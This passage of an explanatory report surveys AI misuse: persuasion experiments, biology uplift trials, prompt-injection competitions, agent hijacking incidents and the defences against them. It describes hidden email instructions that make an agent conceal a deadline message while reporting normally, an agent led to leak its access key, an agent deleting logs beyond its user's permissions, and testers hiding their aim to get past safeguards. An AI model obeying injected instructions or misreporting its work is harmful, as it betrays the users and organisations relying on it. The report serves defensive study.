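The debaters were skilled and had incentives to do well. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically clear improvement, and the AI still moved it by 4.1 points more.

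The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of these claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

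The apparent shortage of talent was therefore partly a shortage of labour, which software can supply more cheaply. One person would need about 2,300 hours to hold ten thousand 14-minute conversations one at a time. An operator with enough computing power could run them all in an afternoon, at a standard the champions could not match.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. This could help a dishonest campaign, but the link to persuasion is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign some AI systems to lie and others to tell the truth.

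The rules of the experiment may also have exaggerated the gap. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so the debaters had to type everything themselves, while a real campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer. The participants also talked to strangers, and a friend or a trusted doctor might do better than either a debater or an AI.

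### From opinions to money and votes

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

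Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two is better established. Participants were also giving away a small sum they had just received, which is easier than giving away savings.

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with the participants. Five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants from the charity experiment gave when they received another £1.

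A shift of 1.9 points on an agreement scale doesn't mean that 1.9% of people changed their vote. Still, some of the effect of one short conversation persisted, and a campaign could repeat the conversation close to polling day. The experiments did not test whether repetition sustains the effect or annoys people.

Reaching voters in the first place may be harder. The researchers paid people for 15 minutes of their attention. A covert campaign would have to find its audience, get past the platforms' checks on fake accounts and keep people talking without paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, but those reports don't establish that the method works.

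An agent might do some of that outreach as well as hold the conversations, but these experiments tested only the conversations. They provide strong evidence that AI removes the shortage of skilled persuaders in text conversations, but little evidence about how much an agent-run campaign would sway the public.

### Novices in the laboratory

Biological weapons are a harder case because somebody has to handle the materials, but AI systems already do well on written and computer-based tests. In a test of practical virology questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those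 with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks.

This increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with the other means available, is called "uplift". Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. For tasks done entirely on a computer, the person's involvement made the results worse, as one would expect from the argument from the missing human.

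Good answers from an AI model may still be of little help with laboratory work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an account by one of the people who set out to test this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

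The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group without AI models did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

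Few participants finished, but the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, which also hints at modest help. The trial is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The novices probably failed partly because manual skills are hard to learn from text, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports. Better models can correct that advice even if they don't improve anyone's manual skills.

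### Experts with newer models

Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5 was very different. The company said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced actors and, in particular, could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these risks. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold, though it said it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment"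 than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about the model's successor, Mythos 5.1.

The strongest sign that the model could substitute for experts came from a benign exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such an expert beat all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

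Six teams is a very small sample, and the estimate of time saved rests on the graders' judgement rather than a comparison with teams that worked without the model. In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely came up with new approaches, was too optimistic, and sometimes carried on with a plan after noticing a flaw. Anthropic did not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

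The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues studied whether novices could carry out laboratory procedures, while Anthropic mainly studied whether people with relevant training could plan better and faster. An expert can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and supply the practical skill that a novice lacks. An imperfect model may therefore be very useful to an expert even if it is nearly useless to a novice.

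The systems also differed. The novices in the 2025 trial typed questions to chat models that were about a year older than Mythos 5, then had to carry out the advice themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with extra software and tools built around them. An agent that could analyse data, check its own calculations and revise a plan over several days would remove some of the errors the novices made. The trial could not measure how much that would help an expert group.

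The trial's organisers made the task easier than it would be in reality by supplying a working laboratory and the materials, which a criminal group would have to obtain. They also made it harder by barring participants from asking other people for help, whereas an actual group might include someone with training.

Anthropic was judging its own product in this assessment. It has a commercial reason to stay below a threshold that would bring heavier restrictions, and perhaps also a reason to advertise how powerful its models are. Its actions at least matched its stated concern, since it released Fable 5, the version of the model for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked, even though this made the model less useful to legitimate users.

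There is little evidence of actual misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who might have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons, according to a Greek summary on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the newspaper that current chatbots had a fairly limited effect on biological risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* said in October that there was no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

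### Why some harms have arrived first

Agents have demonstrably helped attackers break into computer systems, and the Indian cases suggest that attackers now also use them to steal from payment systems. Fully automated romance scams and agent-run influence campaigns remain forecasts, although the experiments make both plausible. Agent-assisted biological weapons are a more distant forecast with weaker evidence, but they could do much more harm.

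How much a mistake sets back the attacker probably explains much of this order. In computer intrusion, a failed attempt loses the attacker almost nothing, as with the invented passwords. A clumsy message may lose a scammer one victim after weeks of conversation, but the other conversations continue. In a laboratory, a wrong instruction can waste days of work and scarce materials, and a novice may not realise that the instruction was the problem. Better models would make fewer mistakes. Machines that automate laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues name among the tools their trial did not cover, could also reduce the time and materials lost to each mistake.

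## When an attacker takes over someone else's agent

The intruders and fraudsters described so far mostly ran their own agents. An attacker can instead redirect an agent that already works for the victim. Companies and private users have given agents access to mailboxes, source code, customer records and payment systems. An attacker who controls such an agent doesn't have to break into each of those systems separately, and the victim pays for the model.

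### Instructions in the wrong place

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of an email the agent has just opened as a single run of text. A well-built database program, by contrast, keeps commands separate from data, so nothing a customer types into the name field can delete the customer list. Developers of language models can only label the parts of the text and train the model to rank the user's wishes above anything it finds in a document. This training usually works, but it isn't guaranteed to.

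Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden instructions in one message lead the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent reports on the other emails as usual, so the user sees nothing odd and misses the deadline.

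### Inherited permissions

The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. A payment system can check whether the agent's account may make a payment, but not whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's email.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gives the example of an invented company. For convenience, the company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments through the agent. This triggers no alerts, because the logs attribute the actions to a trusted agent.

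Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions tricks a trusted program into using its own permissions on their behalf. It doesn't require hidden text. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the IT group asks an agent that installs security updates to also clear the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because it can write to the whole file system. It should have applied the employee's permissions instead of its own.

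### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt to hijack an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting in at least once in a hundred attempts, and a 50% chance in 69. If the developer improves the model so that each attempt has only a 0.1% chance, the attacker's chance over a hundred attempts falls to about 10%, but over a thousand attempts it is 63% again. To keep it below 5% over a thousand attempts, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about one in 20,000.

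Here *n* counts only the hostile messages the agent reads. If an agent handles a thousand emails a day, one of them hostile, and each hostile email has a 1% chance of succeeding, it would take about ten weeks for the chance of at least one success to reach 50%.

Many attackers won't care which agent they hijack. If someone sends a hostile email to 10,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect to control about 100. This average is the number of agents times the chance that each obeys (*n* × *p*), whether or not the attempts are independent. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so the economics are the same as for the cheap break-ins at online shops.

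### Two public competitions

Estimates of *p* come mainly from competitions in which people try to break agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that ran for a month in spring 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. The agents had realistic jobs in 44 settings, such as handling medical records or shopping, but the tools and data were simulated. Dziemian and colleagues report on a later three-week competition on the same platform, with 41 scenarios.

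| | Published 2025 | Published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |
| What counted as success | the agent broke its rules | the agent did the harmful act and, in most scenarios, its reply gave no sign of it |

The two competitions measured different things, so their similar rates don't show that security stayed the same. In 2025, participants could also attack an agent by talking to it directly, as a dishonest customer might. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. A session could contain many attempts, so the 27.1% is not comparable with the later per-attempt figures. The 2026 competition allowed only hidden instructions and set a stricter standard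 for success.

Dziemian and colleagues found that success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 138 attempts against Claude or eight against Gemini. Employees of several companies whose models were tested helped write the paper, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

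More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and how often attacks on it succeeded was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Some model families have improved, though. When the researchers tried a set of proven attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

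These rates probably overstate how often a single message from a real attacker would succeed. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while an outsider would have to find out or guess both. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models, and this reasoning seemed to give one model, Kimi K2, some protection. But participants had to succeed with one message, while a real attacker may be able to build up to a request over several.

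### When attempts are not independent

The formula overstates the danger to an agent whose job is hard to subvert. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their efforts evenly, they would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios, but they broke it in 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others, and an attacker who keeps trying a hard one may never succeed.

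For a known attack, the formula can badly understate the danger. When the researchers reran attacks that had once worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker can therefore fail hundreds of times on their own copy of the agent and send the victim only the version that worked. That single attempt then has perhaps an even chance of success, rather than 0.5%.

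Attacks also carry over from one model to another. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zou and colleagues found the same tendency in 2025 and warned of correlated failures. Thousands of companies build on the same few models, so a single discovery could expose many of them at once. This shared dependence also helps defenders, because a developer who learns of an attack can train its model against it for every customer. The 2026 organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models so that it could do this.

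Successes in the 2026 competition kept growing roughly in line with attempts, and for some models they sped up after participants found a method that worked broadly.

### Hijacked tools in 2026

Criminals already trade in stolen access to AI models, and an attacker stole METR's access through an agent. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the attacker found the agent's control page exposed on the internet and got the agent to reveal the access key for its model. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and spent credits that METR valued at about $600,000. That would have paid for the models in 120 campaigns like the one against online shops.

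In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attacks on cryptocurrency companies by a suspected North Korean group. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that, after breaking in, the attackers altered the settings of the coding assistant Claude Code in the companies' internal code repositories. The assistant could then install a back door when a developer started it. Google's security business also mentioned "backdoored configs" in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

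The attackers changed the software around the model, which is not prompt injection in the usual sense, so a model better at ignoring hidden instructions would not necessarily have helped. Tight control over who can change the settings would have helped, much as a strict rule about configuration files stopped the intruder in Unit 42's September case.

On 29 October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It is the largest theft in which an AI tool played a part, and the hardest to interpret. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. According to the company's initial report, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers infected an employee's work computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of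 two other engineers' machines, and on one of them they found a permission to deploy software. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to launch the theft.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). But the company did not conclude that AI made the transfers, and nobody has completed an independent review, as Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026) points out. Press accounts don't explain how the attackers misused the tool or whether it was an agent.

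Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, said the other steps, including overly broad deployment permissions, did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. The attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the other computers another way. Binance's account is reasonable evidence that a company's own AI tool can help an intruder move around inside the company's systems, but it doesn't establish that anyone hijacked an agent.

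### What the defences cost

Better training lowers *p*, though the competitions suggest it won't soon get as low as one in 20,000. Filters that look for hidden instructions also help, but the Five Eyes agencies expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" the common risks. Other defences are designed on the assumption that someone will eventually hijack the agent, and they limit what the hijacker can do with it. These limits all make the agent less useful. The agencies acknowledge this when they advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency, but they don't estimate how much efficiency organisations would lose.

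Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A calendar assistant should see only the meetings of the person asking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want systems to check permissions at each request, since an approval from last month may no longer be right. They want credentials to expire when the job is done, and METR's attacker would have gained much less from a key that expired within the hour.

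The drawback is that someone has to work out in advance what access the task needs. People value agents largely because they can hand over a goal without spelling out the steps, but a tightly restricted agent will stop whenever a step requires access nobody foresaw. Each stop creates pressure to grant wider access, which is how the hypothetical procurement agent got its excessive permissions.

Least privilege also fails when the harmful act is part of the agent's job, as most of the acts in the 2026 competition were. For example, an agent that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, so an attacker could make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read before the user sees it.

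Another approach is to separate what an agent reads from what it may do. The agencies suggest dividing the work among components with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a company that pays invoices this way, the reader might open each invoice and pass on only the payee, amount and due date. The actuator makes the payment without seeing the invoice, so a hidden instruction to forward the company's mail cannot reach it. A false account number can still reach the actuator and misdirect the payment, unless the actuator checks the payee against a list.

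This works for invoices because the company knows beforehand which facts it wants. It works poorly when the next step should depend on what the material says, as when a programmer asks an agent to read a bug report and fix whatever is wrong. A reader that can pass on free text can also pass on the attack, but without free text the agent loses much of the flexibility that distinguished it from an ordinary program.

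The agencies recommend that a person confirm, before the agent proceeds, any action that could do serious damage or would be hard to undo, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. They add that the designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could otherwise decide that none do. Confirmation takes time and attention, and the agent has to wait, perhaps overnight. It also gives little protection if people approve requests without reading them.

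To save human time, the agencies would let several agents approve moderately important actions among themselves. The competition results give some reason for caution, because an attack that fools one agent has a good chance of fooling another that reads the same poisoned document, even if they run on different models. A checker that sees only the proposed action and the user's original request should be harder to fool.

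The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. An organisation that followed this advice would lose little to a hijacker, but it would also give up many of the uses companies are buying agents for. The growth in payment tools that Stein recorded shows that developers were already moving towards riskier uses.

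## What can limit misuse

Restricting an agent's permissions protects the organisation that runs it but does not stop attackers who run their own agents. Model developers, cloud companies and the owners of targeted systems can all hinder these attackers, though each sees only part of what the attackers do.

### Refusing the request

A developer can train its model to decline harmful requests and can add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block some of them. Both safeguards rely only on the text of the conversation. A burglar and a security tester with a signed contract may ask for the same work, and both can claim to have permission.

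OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have about an even chance of at least one success in eight attempts. But OpenAI also uses classifiers and account checks, and repeated attempts give these more chances to detect the attacker.

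Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an outside test of the model's cyber safeguards. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions they got useful pieces of one by hiding their overall aim and asking for work that looked harmless. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack on a publicly documented flaw, each time with help from a second, weaker model. When the testers stated their aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

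So a model can't detect a purpose that is hidden from it, but hiding the purpose takes work. The four successes took about 18 hours each, or about $900 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier, while the agents that attacked online shops cost about $4 per site. The comparison is rough because the 74 hours include failed tasks and the testers worked in a sandbox. Still, safeguards of this kind make attackers do some of the work that agents would otherwise save them.

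These safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some benign work. It lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security. Criminals can also exploit refusals. ynet's *גוגל* reports that one group found a way to make AI security scanners refuse to examine its malicious code.

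### Watching accounts and banning them

A developer that monitors accounts can see patterns across many conversations, which are better evidence of a user's purpose than a single request. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. One espionage campaign received the maximum risk score although many of its techniques resembled those of medium-risk attackers. The campaign stood out because it used an agent to coordinate them. Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to become a better warning sign than individual prompts.

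Monitoring can lead to a ban or a lesser restriction. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

Bans work badly when a user can easily open another account. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The reseller used a service that kept no record of the content, and automatically sent any request Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the reseller's connection. The reseller returned within days under new identities, and within weeks the researchers were again using Claude to write up their work on a modified virus.

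Anthropic has since closed one of these gaps for its strongest models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the company keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. This gives investigators records to examine but takes some privacy from honest customers. But Anthropic can't see what happens on a rival's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so any one company might see only a few ordinary-looking coding questions. Help Net Security describes a China-linked espionage group that used Claude, Gemini or Codex.

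### Misuse that nobody caught

Developers publish reports on the misuse they stop. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. These reports show how some misuse works, but they can't show how much there is.

A developer may catch only some of the accounts that misuse its model. If the 832 accounts were 50% of the total, the total would be about 1,700, but if they were 5%, it would be about 16,600. Anthropic also caught more than 832 accounts, but it studied only the cases for which it had enough detail.

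Trends have the same weakness. Medium- and high-risk attackers made up 33% of the cases in the first half of the study period and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at catching the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases. Only one involved its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. This is encouraging for the newer safeguards, but no Fable model was available to the public until June, and the report would not include any misuse that got past both the safeguards and the investigators.

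Outside investigators could help estimate *d*. If they found 20 campaigns that relied on Claude, and Anthropic had already banned the accounts behind five, that would suggest a detection rate of around 25%. The true rate would probably be lower, since outsiders mostly find careless attackers, who are presumably easier for Anthropic to catch too.

### Checking who is asking

When a request doesn't reveal its purpose, the developer can check the user's identity and employer. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public got a restricted version, while a small group of testers got first access to the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme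 called Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs since June 2026. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable therefore gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

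It makes sense to vet customers outside the model, because a model can accept claims of authorisation that it has no way to verify. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Even careful vetting doesn't help if a thief takes over an approved customer's account or an approved customer turns out to be dishonest.

Restricting access to a model can also leave out those who most need its help. A small shop that has become worth attacking because agents are cheap is unlikely to be among OpenAI's testers. Anthropic's Claude Security partly addresses this. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest fixes for a person to review, so customers get the findings without direct access to the model, but only companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can buy it. The developers' motives are mixed here as well. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive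 cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company profits from selling the dangerous functions while also deciding who may have them.

### What a cloud provider can see

Some attackers download a model and run it themselves, which leaves no deployer to refuse a request or close an account. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that computing providers could help oversee large deployments of this kind. A provider knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what their software is doing. Inspecting customers' software would also expose honest customers' data.

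Large deployments may stand out, but an attack can be small. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long simulated attack with a leading open-weight model cost about $46, which would be hard to notice on a company's cloud bill.

Stolen cloud accounts, which give attackers free computing, are a bigger problem. According to ynet, a Chinese espionage group has run open-source models on such accounts, avoiding the monitoring on commercial models. In the six-hour credential theft that Mandiant investigated, the attacker also worked from a victim's cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses. An identity check would have passed, because the account belonged to a genuine customer. A provider would do better to look for sudden changes in what a customer runs or spends, and to call the customer when it finds one.

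### The lead over open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The developer can't withdraw the model or ban users, and users can often remove its trained refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how long such models take to match the best closed ones. AISI gave two leading open-weight models 70 security tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on simulated networks. It then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

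| Open-weight model | Test | Similar closed model | Delay | Cost, open against closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | $46 against $85 per run |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network, where it fell short of a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards barely interfered with the testing.

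The delay before open-weight models match closed ones limits what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. An attacker doesn't need to spend 18 hours getting Fable to help if a cheaper open-weight model will do the same job without refusing. Safeguards therefore mostly prevent misuse of abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

The delay gives defenders time to use the best closed models to look for flaws before attackers can get similar abilities without restrictions. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, they would match these two between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027.

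AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports. Kimi K3 came out only about three months after the April models, so the result is consistent with a lag of 4 to 7 months or a longer one.

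A few months is probably enough for a software company to search its main products for flaws and issue fixes, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment that no longer receives fixes. The delay also doesn't help against attacks that open models can already carry out. Martin reports that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

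### At the source or downstream?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that developers cannot make a model safe from misuse, because the harm depends on facts outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, and rules strict enough to stop the fraud would also stop the marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the defence downstream of the model, for example in email filters and better-protected computers.

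People who want to stop some harms at the source doubt that downstream defences can always cope. A company can recover from a break-in and fix the flaw, but nobody can recall a pathogen after it is released. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* quotes Anthropic's view that, without the right safeguards, advanced models' biological capabilities "could have catastrophic consequences". AISI stresses that releasing a dangerous open-weight model is irreversible.

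Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the 2026 intrusions. The good practice the NCSC recommends works whichever model an attacker uses, while controls at the source depend much more on that choice. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the exploit_agent system Google found was connected to both leading commercial models and models running locally. A ban by one company would therefore not necessarily have stopped it.

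The email example understates what a developer can learn from an agent. An agent that conducts a whole intrusion has to see the target and everything it steals. To hide more, an attacker has to do more of the planning, as the Trajectory Labs testers did. Controls at the source are therefore most useful against attackers with little skill, such as the one who relied on ready-made instructions for Claude Code, at least until they switch to an open model.

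Biology is harder for both sides. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, Anthropic couldn't always tell whether the research it investigated was legitimate, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation". If investigators can't establish the purpose from weeks of messages, a model can hardly establish it from a single message. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's premise, but their conclusion doesn't follow when downstream defences might fail catastrophically. Anthropic avoids having to judge the purpose in Fable by blocking almost all biology questions. Such blocks also hinder legitimate researchers, which is a reason to limit them to the few subjects where a single failure could be disastrous.

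### Finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix

Owners of computer systems can fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and this helps whichever model the attacker uses. Someone has to find each flaw and write a patch, and the owner then has to install it.

Agents have sped up the discovery of software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 discovered dozens of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and version 148 fixed the underlying flaws. While OpenAI was testing Astra on known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Astra found and exploited two that nobody had reported. OpenAI began disclosing them to the code's maintainers.

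Defenders may not need restricted models to find software flaws. In Anthropic's tests on 228 open-source projects, the restricted Mythos 5.1 found a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5, which is on general release, in 79.4%. Mythos was better at turning flaws into attacks, getting the top score on 17 targets compared with four for Opus. However, all the test cases had known crashes, and the models might differ more on harder searches.

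There is less evidence that agents speed up repairs. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that Google sells a defence system that includes CodeMender, an agent that fixes flaws automatically. However, the claims for it come mainly from Google. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

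A published fix protects only those who install it, and systems like exploit_agent can use it to attack people still running the old version. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 crashes from Firefox, the model built a working attack in 245 of 250 trials, although the test left out some of the browser's defences.

An organisation is exposed for roughly

*t*(install) − *t*(attack)

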